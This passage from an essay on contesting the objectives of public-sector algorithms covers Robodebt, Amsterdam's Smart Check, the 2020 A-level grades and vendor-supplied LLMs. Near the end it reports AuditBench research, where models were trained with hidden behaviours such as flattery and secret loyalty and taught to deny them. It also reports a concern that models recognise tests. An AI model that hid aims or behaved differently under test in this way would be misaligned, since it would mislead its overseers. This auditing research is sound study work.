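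The brief had linked averaging to 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion. This savings figure came close to being the scheme's real objective but rested on weak assumptions. In extracts from the Royal Commission's report published by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia, the commissioner notes that a mismatch with tax records did not necessarily mean an overpayment. Staff had already reviewed some 20,000 mismatched files for each of the years in question, and had probably found most of the overpayments. A target for dollars recovered also does not distinguish real debts from false ones that people pay because they cannot find their payslips.

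People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-level decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal that rejected income averaging. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest how this could happen. The commissioner recommended a system for bringing important rulings to the attention of senior officials, and the publication of significant first-level decisions. Without publication, a claimant's lawyer might not know that the same argument had already succeeded in another case.

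The Commonwealth Ombudsman had a much better chance to stop the scheme. After heavy public criticism, the department paused it in January 2017 while the Ombudsman investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services officers preparing the cabinet submission. It judged both officials' conduct to be serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corruption. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible. The Ombudsman's favourable report probably made the scheme harder to attack than if there had been no investigation.

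In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, told it that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government announced that November that it would no longer raise debts solely on that basis, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. By then, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion. In September 2026, Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* to deal with payments under a second settlement. About 125,000 people will receive this compensation tax-free, and it will not count as income when the government assesses their benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts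 to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The Royal Commission found in its July 2023 report that the scheme had been flawed from the start. The scheme did not calculate income the way the Social Security Act required, its results were often wrong, and its demands caused suffering to recipients and their families. The commissioner heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

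Green's first stage would have required tests of the averaging, and a comparison with a few hundred sets of payslips would have shown how often it failed. Officials prepared to mislead colleagues might also have written a misleading report, but Green would also require the report to be published, and any welfare lawyer who read the word "averaging" could have quickly explained the problem. Robodebt was defeated because it was illegal, not because of its goal. A lawful version that used real payslips and looked only for overpayments could have had the same savings target and survived all these challenges.

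### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and agencies would explain the automation in plain language and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. The proposed audits don't explicitly cover a system's purpose, although an auditor examining fairness might reasonably ask about it. Other recommendations would help more directly in challenging an objective. The commission said agencies should consult frontline staff while designing a program, respond to their feedback, and document the assumptions behind projected savings.

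Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to budget procedure and to dealings with the Ombudsman are in place. The framework for automated decisions is still missing. In a consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation authorising automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. The consultation closed in January 2025. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells officials who propose legislation that a system making administrative decisions under statute needs express authority in law and must meet the principles of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency. In July 2026, ministers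 were still promising to "develop a framework" (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*).

On 7 September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would create the framework. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would provide transparency about where agencies use automation, a human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The bill-tracking site OPAX lists the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* as before parliament, with no recorded vote. Wright's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that Chaney accepted in her speech that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently, but said the spread of automated tools into disability support, immigration and environmental approvals was causing growing concern.

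A dispute about care for older people gave the bill its urgency. Since November 2025 an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded support they receive at home. Assessors collect the information but cannot change the result, although the department had promised in early guidance that they could. HelloCare (2026) reported that people had asked for 989 reviews by June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. Publicity may explain part of the increase. HelloCare also reported that officials had by then admitted that nobody trialled the algorithm in its final form before its launch.

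In April, critics objected that the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the tool but not the tool itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The investigation then widened. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that in October the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that assessors could not change results even when they judged them clinically inappropriate.

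In July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, but the House of Representatives rejected it. In August the Senate called for the tool's abolition, and Senator Allman-Payne told Aged Care Insite that the tool was "systematically under-assessing need". Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that in November a Senate committee again called for a change in the law to let assessors override the tool. The government expects to offer a review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

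Most of this effort has gone into regaining assessors' power to override the tool, which the housing caseworker already has. An override would help a frail person whose assessor notices a bad result, and there seems to be no good reason the tool lacked one. But if Allman-Payne is right, the algorithm weighs people's needs wrongly, and assessors would have to correct its results one person at a time. Abolishing or redesigning the tool would address that fault, but a Senate resolution cannot compel the government to do either.

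### Delay, paperwork and double standards

Review takes time, and people may suffer while it goes on. Caputo gives the example of the American air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to what the law describes as a "concise" statement. Caputo uses the term "scrutability tax" for the accumulated delay, expense and defensive documentation that such procedures impose on agencies. If an employment service spent three years reviewing a better formula, it would keep applying the worse one to jobseekers during that time.

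Delay can be worthwhile when mistakes are large. Delaying Robodebt by six months would have done very little harm compared with what followed. Green would limit the two stages to high-stakes uses. This seems sensible, but it would give agencies a reason to describe their systems as low-stakes.

A review can also become a formality, with officials completing the assessment after they have signed the contract. One way to check for this is to count how many reviews lead to a changed target, a different threshold or an abandoned project. If 200 assessments in a row lead to none of these, it is more likely that nobody is using them to make decisions than that none of the proposals needed changing.

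A harder objection is that these procedures require evidence from software that nobody requires from existing practice. The housing agency's staff looked only for overpayments long before the agency bought a model, and they would continue to do so by hand if a council rejected it. In Green's table, human decision-making is the default wherever the case for an algorithm is uncertain, and the human decisions don't have to be tested. Green partly answers this by noting that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo. A fairer review would assess the model, the current practice and a simple written rule against the same policy goal.

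There is still a case for holding software to a higher standard than caseworkers, because it can repeat one mistake so quickly that it does much more damage than a caseworker with a bad rule of thumb. Australian officials had been reviewing around 20,000 mismatched files for each year of earnings, and the plan for Robodebt was to make 866,857 checks.

### Could AI make objectives easier to scrutinise?

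Caputo argues that AI could reduce the work of review. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, and no court or congressional committee has the staff to study them all. General-purpose AI could translate technical material, identify the assumptions a decision depends on and answer outsiders' questions about a very long record. A tenants' association could give a model 4,000 pages of the housing agency's procurement documents and ask for every passage that defines an error. If each passage mentioned only overpayments, the association would have learned, without a statistician, that the system's objective was limited to overpayments.

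Caputo proposes three legal changes to support this. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system used in an administrative action, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect amends the rule a system applies would require a new procedure, so the housing agency could not switch to a different target variable and describe it as maintenance. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, rather than to agency expertise in general. Because one audit can cover thousands of decisions, Caputo expects the total burden to fall.

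The first two changes would help people challenge an objective. The third could make it harder, because Caputo's audits would test quality, fairness and accuracy. The housing model might pass all three tests even though it is designed to detect only overpayments, and the agency could then ask the court to defer to the result.

Caputo also warns of "values laundering", in which a choice between competing values is made through an AI system and then looks like a neutral, technical result. Suppose the housing minister asks a model to recommend the best threshold, and adopts its answer of 70 because ten well-written pages of analysis support it. That number depends on how heavily the model weighted a wrongly stopped payment against the other kind of mistake, and the minister may never have seen that weighting. A second model, checking the first for the court, might find the reasoning sound if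 it weights the two mistakes in a similar way. It would be safer to have the model set out what happens to tenants at thresholds of 50, 70 and 90, and leave the minister to pick one and explain why.

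## How affected people can contest and shape an objective

A minister can choose a threshold better after seeing what happens to tenants at 50, 70 and 90, but the tenants still have no part in the choice. Each tenant can dispute a decision about their own payment. To change the software's objective, they need to act together with other tenants, have an official pass their complaints to senior staff, or be invited to take part before the agency builds anything.

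### What one tenant can demand

A tenant who wants to dispute a decision has to know that software played a part in it, find out why it went against them, and reach someone who can change it. The AI Act helps with the first two. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

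The Article 86 right covers decisions that an official makes based on a system's output, so it is broader than the GDPR right in case C-203/22, which concerns automated decisions. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The duty to notify people does not apply yet, and agencies have no settled practice for answering Article 86 requests.

The housing agency could truthfully tell the cleaner that a model estimated an 83 per cent chance that a check would find an overpayment, that the agency stops any payment that scores above 70, and that a caseworker then read the payslips and released the money. This answer reveals the target variable, and a sharp tenant might ask why nobody estimates the chance of an underpayment. Article 86 does not clearly oblige the agency to answer that question. It also provides no appeal of its own, so the cleaner would have to use the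 ordinary appeal under national law.

Winning that appeal would not help the next tenant, just as successful appeals against Robodebt left the averaging in place. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people need a second look with remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

Many people who could appeal do not. In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, and several described obstacles to appealing. Residents may not know that an algorithm contributed to a decision. The procedures can be costly, still rely heavily on paper mail, and make people feel like offenders. Residents who think the city never solves their problems see little point in appealing. A dissertation by Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan, a critic of Dutch welfare practice, who wants citizens to see every file, notification and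 note that the municipality holds on them.

These obstacles compound. If the housing agency wrongly stops 1,000 payments, half of the tenants realise that it has made a mistake, a third of those know where to object, and half of *those* send in the form, the agency receives about 83 objections. Even if it upholds them all, it corrects only about 8 per cent of its errors. Underpaid tenants are even less likely to object, because they may not know that anything is wrong.

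Appealing can be much easier than this. Amsterdam checks parked cars using camera cars that read number plates. A driver who gets a fine has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs of the car, and an outside service will object on the driver's behalf for free. But a driver can win by showing that the car was unloading, which doesn't establish that the city should fine fewer people.

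### Five loops from a dispute to a policy

Alfrink and colleagues showed the civil servants a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that looks for rubbish in the street, and asked what would stop the city from letting residents challenge such a system. From the answers they drew a model with five loops. It starts from the ordinary route of democratic control, in which residents elect a council, policy-makers set a policy, developers turn it into software, and the software and officials make decisions about residents. The loops carry objections back the other way:

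1. A person contests a decision.
2. People contest the development of the system, or take part in it.
3. People contest the policy behind the system.
4. Staff study all the disputes together and send what they learn to the developers.
5. Staff send what they learn to the policy-makers.

The cleaner's dispute would begin in loop 1, with an objection and a caseworker who checks the payslips. Suppose the agency records the reason for every successful objection. After three months it has recorded 300 successful objections, 210 of them from people with irregular hours. In loop 4 the developers get these figures, discover that the model gives too much weight to varying incomes, and correct it. Fewer tenants then lose a payment by mistake, but the model still predicts only overpayments.

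In 40 of the 300 files, the caseworker also noticed that the tenant was receiving too little. Only the minister can decide to search for such cases, so this finding has to reach the minister through loop 5. A tenants' association could act without waiting for this, by asking to test the software during a pilot (loop 2) or lobbying the minister to look for underpayments (loop 3).

If the minister agrees, the software still has to change to match the new policy. The Amsterdam civil servants pointed out that the city updates its policy after an election but has no routine for updating the software. Contracts with suppliers typically last three years, and the city may have to wait for the next one before it can impose new requirements. Even if the cleaner's complaint changes the minister's mind this spring, it could take three years to change the model.

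Amsterdam already had versions of loops 1 and 2, but most public participation happened within projects and didn't affect the policy governing those projects. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that a fully contestable system needs all five loops. Their design proposal is based on what officials told them, and nobody has yet compared cities that have all the loops with cities that don't.

Loops 4 and 5 also have a weakness that the civil servants knew well. Affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than poor ones and get better service as a result. A housing agency that learned only from objections would learn most about the tenants who are good at writing them. This is another reason to check some claims at random.

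### Reasons for a score and reasons for an objective

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design about how explaining AI decisions relates to contesting them. The experts sorted 40 cards, each describing a way to explain or challenge a decision. They also discussed the French family benefits algorithm from the perspective of a claimant it had flagged for fraud.

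Schmude and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* explanations of how a system works from *normative* explanations, which justify its decisions and its use. "Three employers added 28 points" is descriptive, while "We look for overpayments first because parliament cut our budget" is normative and gives a tenant a reason to argue with. Schmude and colleagues also distinguish individual challenges from collective ones, and courts from other channels such as mediation or an ombudsman. A descriptive explanation may be enough for the cleaner's individual appeal, but people campaigning together against the objective need to know the agency's justification.

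One expert observed that people who contest a decision want to protect their own privacy, which is "very different from fighting for privacy with a big P". Others said that explanations and appeals would not help much in some cases, such as when a system exists to impose sanctions or disproportionately selects vulnerable people. A clear explanation would help claimants understand how such a system treats them, but it would not change that treatment.

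The experts also worried about the number of requests. One said institutions would be "submerged by requests" if they did all this properly. Some suggested involving the people affected in the design, so that fewer would need to object later. These are opinions from a small group, partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and several had never heard the term "contestability". Alfrink worked on both studies, so the similarity between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

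### The A-level grades of 2020

Collective challenge can work quickly. In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the coronavirus, and it wanted the replacement grades to follow a similar pattern to earlier years. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by the exam regulator Ofqual, describes the method. Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then predicted how many of each grade a school should receive, using the school's past results in that subject and adjusting for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking determined which student got which grade.

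Ofqual therefore designed the model to hold national results roughly constant and, for similar students, each school's results too. It did this because teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the difficulty to MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80 per cent chance of an A, all of them can reasonably see themselves as A-grade students. In a normal year, 200 of them would miss the grade in the exam, but the model had to pick those 200 without an exam.

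Tes (2020), an education magazine, reported that standardisation lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades and raised 2.26 per cent. It lowered 3.5 per cent by two grades or more. Brilliant students at schools with poor past results were at particular risk. Ofqual knew this and expected appeals to deal with such cases. Students in small classes, which are common in private schools, did better because Ofqual could not standardise their grades reliably and relied more on the teachers' grades.

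The committee had asked Ofqual in early July to publish the model at once so that the public could examine it. According to Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, Ofqual published the details only on results day, 13 August. Students then protested in the streets. The education secretary had just promised a new form of appeal based on mock exams, and Ofqual published rules for it on Saturday 15 August. Taylor told MPs that the education secretary phoned that evening to object. Ofqual withdrew the rules that night and decided on Sunday to abandon the model's results. The government announced the change four days after results day, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020). Students received their teachers' grades unless the model had given them a higher one, according to Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021*.

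The protests were not the only cause of the reversal, since the collapse of the appeals plan and the pressure of university admissions clearly contributed. But the law required Ofqual's grades to be valid, maintain standards and command public confidence. The outcry was therefore evidence that Ofqual was failing in a legal duty, an advantage few benefit claimants have.

The dispute was about the objective more than the model's accuracy. Taylor told MPs that "the fundamental mistake was to believe that this would ever be acceptable". Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair* quotes his view that a better algorithm would not have made the results significantly more acceptable. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that the models used in all four UK nations had lost public confidence.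 Where the regulators had tested public acceptance, they had asked mainly about how grades were calculated, not about the effect on individuals.

It is less clear whether the new objective was fairer. Schools Week (2020) reported that standardisation cut the share of the poorest students with a C or above by 10.42 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the best-off. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that better-off students lost more at A and A*. Taylor maintained that standardisation had reduced the advantage of private schools overall. If so, returning to teachers' grades restored some of that advantage. A successful protest shows that people reject an objective, but the replacement may not treat them better.

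Benefit claimants would find the students' campaign hard to copy. The students got their results on the same morning, knew one another, and could compare the model's grade with their teacher's. Claimants get their letters on different days and have no second figure to compare. A few organisations can sometimes act for them in court, as happened in the case that defeated the Dutch SyRI system. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* notes that people hailed that case as the first to halt a digital welfare system on human rights grounds.

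### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted the people affected by its welfare model before using it on anyone. Caseworkers read each application for social assistance and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to develop Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more incorrect applications among those it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

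In late 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council met with them twice more and in March 2022 advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered age and some other variables discriminatory and worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the plan disproportionate, since only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

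The council had asked whether the city should be predicting at all which applications deserved an investigation. The city responded by removing age and other variables, which left 15, and it took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It did not change what the model predicted. The model still learned from about 3,400 past investigations, with labels that the city admitted were open to interpretation.

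Officials also had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom that helped to obtain the model, gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
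| Share of *flagged* applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality by the second measure, and to Dutch nationals by the third. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The reason was humane, and the Participation Council might well have shared it, but officials still made this value judgment on behalf of the people who would be needlessly investigated.

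To even out this measure, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality. The gap nearly disappeared in tests, but when the city ran the model on almost 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men.

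The city's project page says that the model appeared to do better overall than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at choosing them. Lighthouse Reports' finding is more convincing because it is based on detailed results, although the city calculated the underlying figures itself. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, but would not obviously have removed the new bias.

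In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city's head of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte, a consultancy.

The city dropped Smart Check, as the Participation Council wanted, but mostly because the pilot showed bias, not because the council objected that the whole search was disproportionate. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city might well have continued without answering that objection. More human review would not have answered it either. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, describes one employee who checked the model's advice, another who investigated and a third who made the decision. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked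 why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance and had never applied. The city could have discussed that different objective with the council in 2019.

The city went back to using caseworkers. Its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, was not surprised. She said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory too. The council's members would have preferred the city to address the cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that claimants faced.

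### Letting people set the weights

People have more influence when they can set a system's priorities themselves. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes an experiment with a non-profit organisation that collects surplus food and sends it to charities. Sending a donation to the nearest charity saves volunteers time, but sending it to a poorer district may do more good. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff each built a small model of their priorities, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing down rules. For each donation, every person's model ranked the charities, and these rankings counted as votes.

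The vote used the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. Take a made-up donation with three possible recipients and five voters, where first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Two volunteers | Nearby pantry, school, distant shelter |
| Two charities | Distant shelter, school, nearby pantry |
| One employee | Distant shelter, nearby pantry, school |

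The shelter gets 6 points, the pantry 5 and the school 4, so the shelter receives the food. If the volunteers' votes counted double, the pantry would win with 9 points, and the other two would have 6 each. Someone therefore has to decide how much each group's votes should count, and Lee and colleagues also asked the participants about this.

The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues found that the process improved the fairness of the procedure and the distribution of the food, and exposed inconsistencies in staff decisions. But charities that want food have more in common than a tenant and an auditor do, and nobody in the experiment risked losing money they needed for rent. The organisation had also set the basic task, matching donations with charities, before anyone voted.

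More recently, researchers have tried to give people influence over the rules that govern AI. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, built a tool that lets people search thousands of AI bills and policies, question an AI assistant about them and draft amendments. They tested the reading and questioning features with 24 people who knew little about the two bills they saw. When asked what they would change, participants mostly wanted to know how the bills would apply, including what they covered and who would enforce them. Participants rarely opened the passages the assistant cited, and no legislator had to respond to their questions. The study shows that newcomers can find gaps in a bill with some help, but it did not test whether anyone would then fill them.

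### Objections to participation

A public body can consult people for years and still do what it had planned. Amsterdam's rules for the advisory council that replaced its Participation Council show how little influence consultation may guarantee. The city government abolished the old council after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the executive appoints the new members. It must expressly weigh their advice if it arrives on time, but may reject it. Members of the old council cannot join. The stated purpose is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes members who remember Smart Check.

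Still, the new council may give unsolicited advice on projects as well as policies, and may use what it hears about individual cases. It could therefore object to the target of a future model before the city builds it. Its advice would be more useful if the executive had to publish a reasoned reply.

Panels may also fail to represent the people they are meant to speak for. Civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues that the "usual suspects" often provide the input, while low literacy keeps others away. Participants speak only for themselves, and nobody can vote them out. A city can reserve places, pay people, and hold meetings at community centres and local festivals. In October 2025 Amsterdam reserved at least half of the new council's seats for clients and representatives of their organisations, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet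 Amsterdam* (2025). These measures help, but people with several jobs and changing shifts will still struggle to attend evening meetings.

A more uncomfortable objection is that participation gives poor people unpaid work repairing a system that others designed badly. Some of the civil servants thought that government should take responsibility itself instead of using participation to avoid it. They are right about technical faults. The cleaner should not have to explain to the agency that incomes vary. But expertise cannot establish how bad it is to miss a rent payment compared with repaying a debt later, and tenants know more about that than the agency's staff do. Schmude and colleagues therefore recommend that participation concentrate on a system's values and policies, not its technical details. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, also see deliberation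 on values and trade-offs as the point of involving the public.

Finally, the panel is unelected, unlike the city council. A panel of claimants with a veto could block a check that most residents want, and claimants have an obvious interest in fewer investigations. This is a good argument against a veto but a poor defence of what happened in Amsterdam. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, and felt that the council was "being informed" instead of being asked to vote. In complaining about the lack of democratic control a year earlier, the Participation Council had defended the city council's authority.

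Participation may also fail to produce agreement. Smart Check's project manager doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported the model, and thought the group was too emotional. An official interviewed by Alfrink and colleagues felt that a council which had advised against a similar use of AI had not fully understood the design. Perhaps it hadn't, but people can understand a design and still reject its purpose. Contestability does not have to end in consensus. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes a school of thought that treats AI systems as a place where conflict can be productive. In Amsterdam, this approach would have meant taking the council's refusal to the elected politicians in March 2022, before the city spent another year and a half on the model.

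### How to tell whether influence was real

An outsider can look for evidence of a panel's influence in its meeting dates and agendas. If the panel first met after the agency had chosen the target variable and extracted the data, it could probably influence only the details. The agendas show whether members could propose a different target or no system at all, or could only comment on a finished plan.

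The best evidence that a panel influenced an objective is a change traceable to the panel. An auditor could compare the target, weights and threshold before and after the consultation, and ask who requested each change. Amsterdam was already trying to make its software requirements traceable to the person who set them. For Smart Check, such a record would show that the Participation Council had removed variables but had not changed the target.

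A panel can also lose the argument and still have had a fair hearing. In that case, a named politician should respond to the objection the panel made. Telling the panel that age has been removed from the model does not answer an objection that the search is disproportionate. It also matters whether the panel could pay for its own advice. Part of the €35,000 that Amsterdam spent on Deloitte would have bought the Participation Council some time with an independent statistician.

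Attendance is a cruder sign, but anyone can count it. The Participation Council stopped engaging with Smart Check after six months, while the city continued with it for well over a year.

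## General-purpose models whose objectives come from a vendor

Amsterdam could have changed what Smart Check predicted, because the city had built the model and chosen its target. An agency that uses a large language model has no such target to change. A company trained the model to write, answer questions and carry out tasks for customers worldwide, and the agency describes its own task to it in ordinary sentences.

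Suppose the housing agency replaces its scoring software with a language model and gives it every claim with the instruction "Check whether this tenant receives the right amount and recommend what we should do." The system now includes the minister's promise almost word for word, which the old software never did. But the instruction doesn't specify how much evidence the model should need before it recommends stopping a payment, or whether a tenant with three employers should be treated with extra suspicion. The model will still make a recommendation, and much of what determines it is set outside the agency.

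### Four layers of an objective

The vendor, the company that makes the model, first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. That is a target variable of a sort, but a tenant cannot learn from it how the model will treat a claim. The vendor then trains the model further by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, which gives the model lasting tendencies, such as being agreeable or cautious.

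Some vendors also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. The rules include what a model should refuse to do and whose instructions take priority in a conflict. Because the vendor trains the model towards these rules, they are good evidence of what the vendor wants, though weaker evidence of what the model does.

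The *system prompt* is standing text that the model receives before any request. A supplier that builds a benefits product on the vendor's model usually writes it, and might include a line such as "Protect public funds". The agency's own instructions come last, along with the files and policy manuals it provides.

| Layer | Who can normally see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The vendor, and outside evaluators if the vendor lets them in | The vendor |
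| Published rules for the model's behaviour | Everyone | The vendor |
| System prompt | The supplier, and the agency if its contract says so | The supplier |
| The agency's instructions | The agency | The agency |

An instruction in the bottom row may have less effect than its author expects. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office and told it, among other things, to make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. It lost money. Newer models, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in the same offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation.

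The model may have failed to make a profit as instructed because it was trained to be agreeable, but the experiment could not rule out incompetence. Models are far more capable now and should follow clear instructions better. However, greater capability does not remove the problem for the housing agency, because its instruction is unclear about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

Instructions written in plain language make an objective easier to challenge. A tenants' association can read "Protect public funds" and object to it without a statistician, which it could not do with a loss function. The agency could also draft its instructions with tenants. But the association would be reading only two of the four layers, and a sentence in a prompt does not prove that the model acts on it.

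European law divides responsibility for systems built on general-purpose models among the provider of the model, the provider of the system, and the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, widen existing gaps in what each of the three knows. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice provides the detailed guidance on them.

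Under Article 25 of the Act, an agency that deploys a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as assessing benefit claims, can become the system's provider and take on a provider's responsibilities. Once the high-risk rules apply, the housing agency might have to state in a technical file what the system is designed to optimise for, even though it has never seen how the vendor trained the model.

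### Looking for an aim that nobody has disclosed

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting an unusual aim in a model and checking whether the auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to one country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked about it. The system prompt gave each model a fictional name and maker but did not mention the behaviour, so reading the prompt would not have revealed it.

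The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target at length and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools. When it could do only what an ordinary chat user can, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. With the best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent.

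Tools that examined the inside of the model helped with some targets, but none matched the best tools that worked from the outside. That is mildly good news for public buyers, who will seldom have inside access. The auditor's success also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour, which a housing agency would not know about the model it had bought. With the best tool, the auditor's success rate was 86.6 per cent on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but models that had learned from example conversations were much harder to audit.

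The choice of test scenarios mattered too. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor transcripts from a standard set of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But it detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. An agency that relied on a vendor's general safety tests could easily miss a behavior that appears only in housing claims.

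These figures may understate how well today's best auditors would do, since a stronger model might do better than Haiku 4.5. But the test was also easier than a real audit. The auditor knew there was one behaviour to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues could check its guesses against the known answer. An agency with ten guesses about a real model would still have to work out which, if any, was right.

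### What METR could confirm

Vendors audit their own models and know much more about them than their customers do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. It rates severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic does not know about, as "very unlikely". Four lines of argument support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

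Four moderately good arguments can together make a strong case, but a much weaker one if a single hidden fault could defeat several of them. Anthropic lists one possible fault of this kind among the report's limitations: models may recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes.

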